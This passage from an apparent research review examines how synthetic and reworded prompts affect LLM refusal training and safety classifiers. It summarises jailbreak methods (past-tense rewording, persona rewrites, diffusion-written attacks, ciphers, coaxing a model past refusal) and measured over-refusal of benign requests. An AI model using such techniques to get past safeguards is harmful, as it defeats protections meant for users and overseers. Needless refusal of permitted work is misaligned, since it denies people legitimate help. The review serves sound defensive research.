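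Three language-processing specialists also rated 50 examples from each dataset without knowing the source. TRIDENT's own examples did best, with 48 of 50 scoring 4 or 5 out of 5, against 17 of 50 for WildChat. But the scale gives higher scores to more malicious prompts, from those whose malicious intent is "unclear or weak" to those that are "extremely malicious and hazardous". A well-disguised attack, which Golchin and Wetter would consider realistic, would lose points for its disguise. The scale also covers grammar and the quality of the accompanying answer, so these ratings can't be used to judge realism.

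### What practitioners think of persona-based rewrites

TRIDENT generates prompts by having a model play invented characters, such as a greedy hacker. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar technique that rewrites existing prompts in the voice of a persona. Eleven practitioners who evaluate and red-team generative AI at work tried it. They first spent about 10 minutes rewriting prompts by hand and 10 minutes using a tool that rewrites them by risk category and attack style. They then had about 30 minutes to write their own personas and edit the results.

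One of the 11 said that most of the rewrites sounded like "outgroup" members describing a group, not like members of it. A prompt that Deng and colleagues print from their automated tests has this quality, because its supposed author introduces herself as "a concerned stay-at-home mom". The term "mom discreetly" was among the ten most distinctive of successful prompts with this persona. If only the harmful class contained such prompts, a classifier could learn to treat "mom" as a sign of harm.

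The other practitioners were more positive. All of them found the persona-based rewrites more "organic" than the category-based ones, and two called them "more natural and conversational". They were comparing one kind of machine-written prompt with another, so their praise is compatible with the criticism. Nobody asked them to pick out the real prompts from a mixed set of real and rewritten ones. They broadly agreed that users should not expect the tool to produce realistic data ready for use.

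Some people found unrealistic rewrites useful anyway. One said the rewrites were plausible, though not necessarily things they would say themselves, and that the rewrites suggested attacks they would not have thought of. Another thought the right use of the tool depends on whether the aim is to find vulnerabilities to deliberate attacks or problems in everyday use.

Human authorship did not guarantee realism either. Ten of the 11 wrote a persona based on themselves, usually including hobbies and personal background. When they wrote about an invented person, they emphasised skills and expertise. They were more reluctant to push towards harmful content in the first person, and one said it felt "too close". A team that wants harmful prompts may therefore get more of them from invented experts, but those prompts would be further from anyone's real experience. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this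 conflict.

The study is small, and its practitioners came from the researchers' own network. Everyone used the three methods in the same order, so practice may have made the last one seem better. The remark about outsiders is one person's opinion, but Deng and colleagues take it seriously and also call some of their generated personas stereotypical.

### Starting from real queries

*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by inferring personas from real queries instead of inventing personas and asking what they would say. A model is given a query from WildChat or a similar collection and infers who might have sent it. The model then writes a task and a set of background facts, which a simulated user reveals gradually in conversation. The paper is about assistants that carry out tasks with software tools, not safety, but the method would work with any collection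 of real prompts.

In a finance example from Lv and colleagues, inventing the persona first produced an estate agent with three unrelated questions about money. Working backwards produced a finance manager whose questions all concerned the purchase of one Irish company. The paper prints only two such comparisons, so they illustrate the difference without measuring it.

They also analysed 16,000 real sessions, half from their own assistant and half from public data. About 76% had more than one user message. In those longer sessions, users sent an average of 25.8 messages, and in 38.7% of them the user corrected the assistant at least once. AdvBench and HarmBench, like most of the datasets in these audits, consist of isolated requests. Even a perfectly worded isolated request does not reproduce the corrections and missing details of a real exchange. However, office tasks may not be representative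 of harmful conversations, and an attack may take only one message.

The simulated users match real ones on some measures but not others. Their median message is about 100 characters long, compared with 82 for real users. But they average only 9.3 messages per session, against about 20 in the real data, and 96% of their sessions have more than one message. Veyret and colleagues' tests of simulated customers showed that even a perfect match on such measures would be weak evidence of realism.

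### Faults that augmentation passes on

Real seeds can also be unrepresentative, and expanding them can reproduce the skew. Lv and colleagues' program worked as intended, but its 6,300 personas reflect the skew in its seeds. Only 19% of the simulated users are non-technical, while 37% are experts, which Lv and colleagues attribute to the large number of developers in the source collections.

A developer who makes ten rewordings of every prompt in the red-team dataset AdvBench gets 5,200 new prompts but still covers only about 207 different requests. A request that already has 20 near-copies in the dataset gets 200 rewordings, while a unique one gets ten. The persona-based rewrites in Deng and colleagues' automated tests were similarly limited, because they started from at most 150 HarmBench prompts and a new persona mainly changes who is asking and why.

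Rewording prompts can correct the balance between topics but not a shortage of distinct requests within a topic. Malware makes up 2.1% of Kumar and colleagues' 10,931 training examples, or about 230. Adding roughly five rewordings of each would raise the share to the 11.8% found in the benchmarks, but the model would still see only about 230 different requests about malware.

Comparing augmented prompts with real ones does not show whether the differences come from the augmentation program or from the seed prompts. A developer also has to compare the seeds with real prompts, and none of these audits of safety datasets includes both comparisons. If a classifier can already tell the seeds from real prompts with an AUC of 0.998, the score can hardly rise after rewording, however unnatural the reworded prompts are, but topic shares and label audits can still reveal further drift.

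## What training experiments show about refusal and classification

Comparing augmented prompts with real ones shows how far the augmented prompts have drifted, but only a training experiment can show whether the drift does any harm. Most such experiments change several things at once, including the wording, the number of distinct requests and the ratio of refusals to ordinary answers, so the main difficulty is working out which change caused the result.

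### Generating prompts to fit harmful answers

Hu and colleagues trace the failures of refusal training to two sources. The training set may lack some ordinary phrasings of a harmful request, or the model may be unprepared for the most damaging small change to a request in the set. Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately difficult inputs, usually addresses only the second. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training, tries to address both.

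The researchers took 100 harmful behaviours from the training part of HarmBench and paired each with an answer that a compliant model might give. They then used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing parts of a text instead of writing strictly from left to right. They held each harmful answer fixed and had the model fill in 1,000 prompts that could have led to it. They tried every prompt on the model they were about to train, had a judge score how harmful each response was, and kept the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, 1,600 in total.

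Training then minimises

average of max over δ [log p(y | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ)] + λ · K.

Here x is a generated prompt, y is the harmful answer, r is a refusal, and δ is a change to the prompt's embeddings. The search looks for the δ that most favours the harmful answer over the refusal. The bracket equals about 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20) if that change makes the harmful answer 20 times as likely as the refusal, and about −3.0 if the refusal is still 20 times as likely. Training lowers this number. K measures how far the model's answers to ordinary conversations have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets how much weight K gets.

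A theorem supports the use of generated prompts. It considers, for each harmful answer, the total variation distance between the natural-language prompts that lead to that answer and the prompts that the diffusion model generates for it. If these distances average at most ε and the loss lies between −M and M, the expected losses on generated and natural prompts differ by at most 2Mε. The proof applies the general total variation bound to each answer and averages the results. With M = 5 and ε = 0.1, the expected losses differ by at most 1.

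The guarantee does not cover the training set that the researchers used. It assumes that the harmful answers are a fair sample of all harmful answers, but theirs came from 100 behaviours. It also applies to the diffusion model's unfiltered output, whereas the researchers kept only the 1.6% of generated prompts that passed a filter. Because all the kept prompts pass the filter, the distance between them and the full set of generated prompts is at least 0.98. Even a perfect diffusion model would not make the filtered prompts representative. The value of ε is also assumed rather than measured.

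### Which part of the method did the work

Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 requests from JailbreakBench with five kinds of attack, and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded. For Llama3-8B, this worst-case attack success rate was 36%, compared with 77% for the next-best method, MixAT. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 18% and 75%.

One attack accounts for nearly all of this lead. It uses a diffusion model to write the prompts, which is also how the researchers produced their training data. Against the MixAT version of Llama3-8B, it succeeded on 77% of requests. The other four attacks succeeded on 1% to 4% each, so together they succeeded on between 4% and 10%. Against Distributional Adversarial Training, those four together succeeded on between 8% and 18%. MixAT may well have been the safer of the two against attacks that did not resemble the new training prompts.

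Prompts that a diffusion model wrote to attack Llama3-8B also worked on five other models, much more often than two other kinds of attack did, so they seem to expose weaknesses that many models share. But the experiment shows only that the method covers what this generator produces, which may differ from what attackers write.

The researchers also trained models with each half of the method alone. The table shows attack success rates for Llama3-8B and the share of requests it answered in XSTest, a set of benign requests that look harmful.

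| Training | Any attack | Diffusion-written prompts | Randomly corrupted prompts | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 99% | 66.0% |
| Generated prompts only | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Worst-case search only | 88% | 88% | 0% | 46.4% |
| Both | 36% | 32% | 0% | 46.4% |

Each half protected against a different attack and did little against the other. The worst-case search also shows that unrealistic training data can help. It changes the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, and the result usually doesn't correspond to any text. Yet it stopped every attack that used scrambled words and random character changes, while the fluent generated prompts hardly affected these attacks.

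As the number of generated prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion attack fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of XSTest requests answered stayed at around 40%. The set contained the same 100 behaviours throughout, so this is good evidence that adding prompts for the same behaviours can improve protection.

Prompt quality also mattered. At equal levels of compliance, a model trained on the 16 best prompts per behaviour resisted the diffusion attack 78% of the time, compared with 39% for a model trained on the 16 worst. Training on a single good prompt per behaviour gave 46%. With 100 test requests, chance could explain the difference between 46% and 39%, but not the one between 78% and 39%.

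Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts have to come from the natural distribution of harmful requests. But their test ranked prompts by how effective they were against the target model, so it does not isolate the effect of realism. A plain request in everyday words is realistic, but it would rank near the bottom if the model already refused it. Other prompts may have ranked low because they were garbled or no longer asked for anything harmful, in which case the problem was label drift. Isolating realism would require comparing natural and unnatural prompts that were equally harmful and equally effective.

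### The cost in refused benign requests

After Distributional Adversarial Training, Llama3-8B answered 46.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, down from 66.0%. The worst-case search alone caused the same drop. On Qwen2.5-14B, the generated prompts seemed to add to the drop, since the share fell from 74.8% to 54.4% with the search alone and to 46.4% with both. When Hu and colleagues varied the training settings, their method gave more protection than the older ones at any given level of compliance. A developer can therefore keep compliance near its original level, but only with about as much robustness as the older methods offered.

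An earlier experiment shows how much over-refusal depends on the rest of the training set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that models which refused harmful requests often answered them when they were reworded in the past tense. As a defence, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on rewordings of 50 other requests. They counted an attack as successful if any of 20 attempts at a request worked. They kept the 394 refusals the same and varied the number of ordinary conversations mixed in. They measured over-refusal on 100 borderline but benign requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

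| Share of refusals in the training set | Ordinary conversations (approx.) | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The defence carried over to requests the model had not seen in training, so the model learned something more general than 50 specific refusals. It may have learned to use the past tense as a cue to refuse, because all the refusals in the training set were to past-tense questions. The benign test matched the harmful requests by topic but not by tense, so it could not show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless questions about history.

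Choosing ordinary conversations well may be a more efficient way to limit over-refusal than adding more of them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the cues in harmful training prompts that a model may come to associate with refusal, and generates benign prompts that contain the same cues. The researchers compared 248 of these matched prompts with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. In one set of experiments on Llama 2, training with Alpaca sharply increased refusals of benign requests. Training with the matched prompts kept those refusals much lower and still made the model safer against harmful requests. This fits Raghunathan and colleagues' small example, in which a benign role play corrects the weights that a harmful role play has distorted. The benign prompts need to share the harmful prompts' surface features, and a large general dataset may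 contain very few that do.

### Whether refusal training needs reworded prompts

Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2025), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, found that safety training often transfers poorly to natural rewordings of requests that a model already refuses. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that fixing this does not always require adding rewordings to the training set, and that adding them is not always enough.

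*AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects some of a model's attention heads (components that move information between words) and learns how strongly to scale them. The full training set contained plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, and prompts with machine-optimised text added. The researchers also trained the defence on each of these three types alone.

| Harmful training prompts | Attacks rejected | Benign prompts passed | Over-refusal |
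|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 96.58% | 97.68% | 10.08% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 98.52% | 10.32% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32% | 97.00% | 11.12% |
| Machine-optimised prompts only | 97.18% | 97.96% | 11.44% |

Plain requests alone did almost as well as the full mixture. Jailbreaks written by people gave the highest rejection rate, but also slightly more errors on benign prompts. The differences are probably small because scaling a few heads strengthens a refusal mechanism that the model already has, and any clearly harmful prompt can be used to locate that mechanism. Fine-tuning a whole model gives it far more capacity to memorise the form of its training prompts.

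How a model learns from rewordings may matter as much as the rewordings themselves. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) paired 100 harmful requests from HarmBench with jailbreak versions of them. In the ordinary approach, the original model answers the plain request, usually with a refusal, and fine-tuning then teaches the model to respond to the jailbreak version with that same text.

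Their alternative has the model write its own answer to the jailbreak version at each training step. A frozen copy of the original model sees only the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. The training signal for token t is

log p_student(token t | jailbreak version) − log p_teacher(token t | plain request).

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.005, their log probabilities differ by about 4.6, and training makes that token less likely. If the probabilities are equal, the difference is zero. Training therefore corrects the student's own outputs instead of giving it a fixed text to copy.

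The researchers then trained an attacker separately against each defended model and tested it on 100 other requests. Models trained in the new way resisted about 99% of the time. For ordinary fine-tuning, the abstract gives 87% as the average resistance, but the introduction gives it as the share of requests that the attacker broke, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Both methods used the same jailbreak pairs, so the prompts themselves cannot explain the difference. Han and colleagues attribute it to ordinary fine-tuning's tendency to memorise surface forms. Ordinary fine-tuning also damaged general ability more in some cases, including a 28-point drop on a mathematics test. The main measures for the jailbreak experiment do not include over-refusal, so a model that had become too cautious could still have scored well.

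### Classifiers meeting an unfamiliar dataset

Safety classifiers have a similar problem with surface forms, which is easy to miss because they are usually tested on prompts from the same sources as their training set. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this inflates their scores. The study combined 18 public datasets containing 105,000 examples. Of these, 47% were malicious, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The classifiers were linear probes on the internal activations of four language models.

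Standard cross-validation mixes all the datasets, splits the examples into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the classifier trains on all the datasets except one and is tested on that one. Fomin merged two closely related datasets for this evaluation, which left 17. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Given one malicious and one benign prompt, the classifier therefore scored the benign one as more likely to be malicious 0.4% of the time in the first test and 8.8% of the time in the second. Across the four models, the gap in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

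Results for single datasets varied much more. Six datasets had their own test sets, so Llama-3.1-8B could be compared on each with and without training on examples from the same source. Accuracy on one was 97.9% with those examples and 96.7% without them. On another, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1% without them. On a collection of ordinary company emails, the false alarm rate rose from about 1% to 17%. Success on one dataset also did not predict success on a similar one. When each dataset was new to it, the classifier recognised 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, although both contain direct harmful requests.

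The benchmark's composition may explain part of the gap. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so anything that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. But single-class datasets cannot explain the whole gap, because it still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both classes.

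Fomin looked for shortcuts by comparing the weight that a probe gives to a feature when it trains on all the data with the weight it gives when one dataset is missing. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into more interpretable parts. The retention score of feature j is

r_j = the lowest value of (weight without dataset i) / (weight with all datasets), over all i.

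If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe but only 0.2 when one dataset is missing, its score is 0.1, so nearly all of its apparent usefulness came from that dataset. With a cut-off of 0.5, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend a good deal on the cut-off. For the Llama model, the share is 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

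Removing all 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard corrections did not close the gap either. One correction, which removed the directions in the activations that best identified the source dataset, raised accuracy on one unfamiliar dataset by 21 points but lowered it on another by 34. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps identify an attack.

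None of this involved augmentation, but the same test suits augmented data well. If a developer makes prompts by paraphrasing, back-translation and adding personas, a random split puts all three styles in both the training set and the test set. Withholding every back-translated prompt from training, for instance, would show whether the classifier works on a style it has not seen. The result would still not estimate performance on production traffic. Fomin notes that the test overestimates performance when the datasets share methods, and that it can overestimate or underestimate performance when they do not represent real use.

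A smaller comparison found an even larger drop. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 that the researchers wrote. The classifier with the best overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91% of the public prompts and 34% of the new ones. The difference is too large to be chance, even with 145 prompts. But 34% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so the new prompts were probably harder as well as less familiar, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

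### New requests compared with edited ones

If classifiers fail on unfamiliar prompts, a developer could edit existing prompts or generate entirely new ones. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches while training a safety classifier with 435 million parameters to imitate Llama-Guard-3, which has 8 billion.

In one experiment, researchers got around a language model's tendency to refuse and had it write 100,000 new harmful instructions. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each instruction. Llama-Guard-3 then labelled the instruction by itself and with each answer. An instruction that came out too mild could therefore get a benign label, which avoids the kind of label drift that Casula and colleagues found in paraphrased hate speech. However, the small model trained on these labels also learns Llama-Guard-3's mistakes.

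The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve on four test sets, averaged over three training runs. This area runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier ranks harmful items above benign ones. The last column gives the average F1 score at a single cut-off.

| Augmentation | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuardMix | Average | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
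| None | 0.787 | 0.684 | 0.881 | 0.834 | 0.796 | 0.727 |
| Random word edits | 0.839 | 0.714 | 0.879 | 0.832 | 0.816 | 0.713 |
| Prompts from a generator trained to find harmful ones | 0.779 | 0.719 | 0.884 | 0.838 | 0.805 | 0.728 |
| HarmAug | 0.879 | 0.755 | 0.884 | 0.827 | 0.836 | 0.736 |

HarmAug had the best averages, but its gains came entirely from two test sets. On WildGuardMix, the source of the original training data, it did slightly worse than no augmentation. One would expect this pattern if the new prompts widened the range of inputs the classifier could handle but did not help with familiar ones. Lee and colleagues report that a clustering program found 65 groups of instructions in the original data and 332 after augmentation.

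The random edits, which swap, delete and insert words or replace them with synonyms, raised the average area under the curve from 0.796 to 0.816 but lowered F1. Because the area reflects every possible cut-off and F1 only one, the edits probably improved the ranking of prompts but made the usual cut-off a worse choice. A developer who looked only at F1 would have rejected the edits, when changing the cut-off might have been enough to fix the problem.

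The advantage of new requests over random edits also depended on which model wrote the requests. The main result used Gemma-1.1-2b, the smallest generator tested. With five other generators, the average area ranged from 0.812 to 0.822, compared with 0.816 for random edits, and only one of the five scored below the edits. All of the generators beat the edits on F1. The gains also shrank as the number of new instructions grew from 20,000 to 100,000, possibly because the instructions began to repeat one another.

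In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the small classifier and Llama-Guard-3 on 25 encoded request-and-answer pairs, mixed with ordinary training data. Neither model could handle prompts in this encoding beforehand. The small classifier's area under the curve on encoded prompts rose from below 0.5 to above 0.9, and it stayed above 0.8 on WildGuardMix. Llama-Guard-3 continued to struggle. At least for the small model, training on text that no ordinary user would write fixed a specific weakness without obvious damage elsewhere. The experiment used only one encoding, so it does not show whether the result holds for others.

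### When copying real examples works better

Results from ordinary text classification suggest caution about generated data. Inoshita's benchmark covers sentiment, news topics, question types and emotions, but not safety. Its results favoured the method described earlier that repeats real examples from rare classes. That method mixes the embeddings of two examples from the same class, finds the real training text closest to the result, and adds another copy of that text to the set. Every added text is therefore real and has the label of its class.

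The largest difference appeared on a dataset with 28 emotion classes, where the most common class had over 500 times as many examples as the rarest. F1 averaged over the classes was 0.182 without augmentation and 0.292 with repeated examples. Inserting random punctuation gave 0.284, and both back-translation and random word edits gave 0.277. Paraphrasing with a language model gave only 0.237. On balanced datasets with few classes, the choice of method made almost no difference.

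The simple methods outperformed the others mainly in classes with 20 to 250 examples. Above that range, all methods did about equally well. On the six rarest emotions, the simple methods scored zero, while two methods that generate new text occasionally scored between 0.07 and 0.33. A harm with a dozen known examples may therefore need a different approach from one with a hundred.

Paraphrasing did not have the same benefit when data were scarce. On a dataset of 13 emotions, it scored lower than repeating examples at all four training-set sizes, from 500 examples (0.047 against 0.074) to 5,000 (0.560 against 0.597). The language-model method mentioned earlier, which did slightly better on small training sets, writes new texts to fill out clusters within each class. This fits the *HarmAug* results, where new requests also did better than a method that only altered old ones.

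Inoshita concludes that augmentation should preserve class structure, meaning how examples of each class are spread out in the embedding space, and that diversity matters less. Inoshita's explanation is that generated texts sometimes belong to the wrong class and so mislead training. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the benchmark does not count wrong labels. One method also produced texts two to four times as long as the originals, and some methods changed the balance of classes more than others. Either difference could have lowered the scores.

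Safety data may behave differently, since a reworded harmful request usually stays harmful. Attackers also look for wordings that the classifier has not seen, and copying real examples does not protect against those.

### Agreement between wordings is not accuracy

Paraphrases can also be used to train a classifier to give all versions of a text the same score. This needs no labels, but the common score still has to be chosen. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested this with six classifiers that judge a model's answers. They reworded the answers, not the prompts, so their findings apply to prompt augmentation only by analogy.

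Classifiers can be trained to score different versions of an answer consistently by using the average score as the target, but a single outlier can distort that average. For example, if five versions of an answer get safety scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, the 0.9 pulls the average up to 0.38. Training towards averages made the classifiers more consistent, but partly by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy on a standard test fell. Some of the trained classifiers no longer placed any answer in the confidently unsafe range.

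Pinneri and Louizos got better results with a target that depends on how the scores are skewed. The method uses a low score near the main group if a few versions look much safer than the rest, and a higher one if a few look much less safe. With this target, the larger Llama Guard 3 became more consistent and its accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. Four of the other five classifiers gained between 1.2 and 3.3 percentage points, and one lost 0.1.

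The improvement did not carry over fully to unfamiliar styles, such as legal language or pirate speech. After training, Llama Guard 3 changed its label less often on answers confidently labelled unsafe (37%, down from 58%), but more often on those confidently labelled safe (10%, up from 6%). Because most answers in use are safe, the increase could matter more in practice.

### Where the results agree and where they cannot be compared

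The clearest finding across the experiments is that a model's score on prompts like its training data is a poor predictor of its score on other prompts. Fomin's classifiers lost accuracy on new datasets, and Hu and colleagues' baselines withstood familiar attacks but not prompts written by a diffusion model. The evidence for adding benign prompts that resemble harmful ones is also fairly good, although for refusal training it comes from small experiments. Encoded prompts, random word edits and changes to embeddings each helped on some test, even though none of them looks like ordinary writing. This is consistent with the image experiments described earlier.

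The experiments appear to disagree about whether more varied prompts help. More generated prompts per behaviour made Llama3-8B more robust, and new instructions improved a small classifier, but paraphrases did worse than copies in the emotion benchmark, and plain requests were nearly enough for *AttentionSwitch*. These findings may all be correct. Hu and colleagues kept only prompts that worked, Lee and colleagues relabelled theirs, and the paraphrases in the emotion benchmark kept the label of the original. The test sets differ too much to show whether these ways of handling prompts and labels explain the disagreement.

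A lower attack success rate in one study may mean only that its attackers had fewer tries. Andriushchenko and Flammarion allowed 20 attempts per request, while some of the attacks in Hu and colleagues' tests allowed about 1,000. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed 64% of the time.

Over-refusal rates have the same problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that Llama-3 8B refused 19% of their borderline benign requests, while Hu and colleagues found that it failed to answer 34% of those in XSTest. Both tested the same model, though possibly with different instructions. The 15-point gap is nearly as large as the full amount by which Distributional Adversarial Training worsened results on XSTest.

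Fomin's probe and the classifier in *HarmAug* were both tested on HarmBench, but their scores are not comparable. The probe's 43% is the share of harmful requests it flagged without seeing any answer, while the classifier's 0.88 measures how well it ranked pairs of requests and answers. None of these experiments compared augmented datasets fairly. That would require training one model on several augmented versions of the same seeds, with checked labels and equal numbers of prompts, and testing every version on the same real requests from users and attackers.

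## Evidence from deployed safety classifiers

A company that runs a safety classifier can test it on what its users write, which outside researchers can seldom do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese security company Sangfor have published tests that use real traffic. But companies improving a product change many things at once and rarely check which change mattered.

### Public, synthetic and real prompts at OpenAI

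Markov and colleagues first described OpenAI's moderation system in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so its scores are a poor guide to current classifiers. Their study is still useful because they added different kinds of training data in stages, starting with about 90,000 public examples, then adding 69,000 synthetic ones, and then 60,000 labelled examples from production traffic. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve on production traffic.

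| Category | Public data | Synthetic data added | Production data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

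Synthetic examples helped in seven of the eight categories. Production examples helped in all eight, and helped more than the synthetic ones in seven. Realistic wording is probably only part of the reason, because the production examples also followed OpenAI's own definitions of harm, which often differ from those used in academic datasets. Because the researchers added production data last, the experiment does not show how much synthetic data would help a classifier already trained on production data.

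To find harmful examples in production traffic, Markov and colleagues used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. The classifier scored 500,000 production samples, and annotators labelled about 2,000. Some were chosen at random, some had high scores, and some had scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Threatening hate made up 0.67% of this selection and 0.03% of a purely random one, a 22-fold difference. In a batch of 2,000, that is about 13 examples instead of fewer than one. In the other categories, the selection contained 10 to 21 times as many examples as the random one.

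About 40% of the samples selected by active learning had at least one harmful label, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Active learning therefore multiplied the odds of a harmful label by about 19, so it shifts the balance of classes much as augmentation does, even though every prompt is real. It also misses harmful prompts that the classifier confidently scores as safe, which only the random part of the selection can find.

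Markov and colleagues recommend public datasets for getting started, but warn that they can make a classifier worse once enough well-labelled data is available. Some of these datasets also introduced shortcuts. Their classifier gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic collections of short tweets. It also tended to flag the phrase "all immigrants" by itself, and 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase were hateful.

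The team also tried domain-adversarial training, which discourages a classifier from relying on features that distinguish public text from production text. It used another 100,000 unlabelled production examples. When all the labelled data was public, scores rose in all eight categories, and the self-harm score went from 0.063 to 0.281. With labelled production data in the training set, the self-harm score rose only from 0.621 to 0.632, and three categories got slightly worse.

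### What Anthropic's refusal rates measure

Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers, described in January 2025, on synthetic prompts and transformed versions of them, such as translations. It generated the prompts from a "constitution", a set of written rules that lists restricted and allowed subjects. The training set also included harmless data from outside contractors, but no production data. Sharma and colleagues report results on Claude.ai traffic for three versions of the classifiers.

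| Version | Restricted subject | Result on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% refused |
| Improved version | Same rules as the prototype | About 1.74% false positives |
| Chemical-weapons version | Chemical weapons only | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |

The prototype's 44% refusal rate and the last version's 0.38 percentage points are not directly comparable, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much better training data reduced needless refusals. The 44% covers all refused traffic, while the 0.38 points are an increase over what the model already refused without classifiers. The last version also covered a much narrower subject. In addition, the researchers had designed the prototype and set its cut-offs to stop as many attacks as possible, even if that meant refusing more requests from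 ordinary users. A stricter cut-off can greatly raise the refusal rate without any change in the training prompts.

The 1.74% is a fairer comparison with the 44%, because both versions enforced the same rules. But the improved method introduced a fuller list of harmless topics, more transformations, new cut-offs and a different underlying model all at once, so these figures cannot show how much of the 44% was due to unrealistic prompts.

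The 0.38-point increase in refusals comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.55 points. The increase also varies widely between users. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked an additional 3.4%, about nine times the overall figure.

The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers could not judge complex technical content, and they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness. A gap in the training data may also have contributed, because the published list of harmless chemistry topics mostly covers everyday and school-level chemistry,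 such as cooking, cosmetics and cleaning products. Few people type exam questions into a chatbot, so 26% is not an estimate of how often the classifiers would block a working chemist.

### Which training prompts helped

In some experiments, Anthropic changed one part of the training data at a time. In one, the researchers varied the number of transformations and measured how many attacks the classifiers caught within a fixed limit on false positives. They set their limits using WildChat and OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. For the complete system, the limits allowed the classifiers to raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and 5 percentage points on OR-Bench.

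Using more transformations generally raised detection within the limit. This is good evidence that variety can help even when the prompts look nothing like ordinary messages. It does not show that the burden on users stays constant, because the limit applied to public prompts, not Claude.ai traffic.

Some test attacks used the same transformations as the training data, so Sharma and colleagues also assembled 5,681 attacks that used different ones. The classifiers that read the model's answers did better on these unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar attacks often confused the guarded model, and that its garbled answers looked suspicious. A high detection rate on very strange attacks may therefore overstate how well a classifier detects subtle ones.

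Harmless examples mattered at least as much. Adding synthetic examples written from the list of allowed topics improved robustness by over 40%, even though the training set already contained ordinary harmless data. Harmless examples help because a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a lenient cut-off to stay within the false-positive limit, and a lenient cut-off lets attacks through. Removing harmless chemistry examples, harmful requests about other subjects, or harmless requests about other subjects also made the classifiers worse.

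Training examples near a classifier's decision boundary are useful only if they are labeled correctly. For the prototype, Anthropic had a language model invent new attacks, and adding these to the training data helped. For the chemical-weapons version, the team dropped this source because its supposedly benign examples were too similar to what the constitution prohibited. Those examples added label noise near the boundary, where clear examples mattered most.

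Anthropic avoided a similar problem with coded messages by changing the rule. Its instructions to the classifiers count any attempt to teach the model a cipher as harmful, whatever the hidden message is, so even an encoded version of a harmless question deliberately gets a harmful label. The prompt's form no longer misleads the classifiers because it is part of the definition of harm, but the policy blocks people who want to use ciphers for fun.

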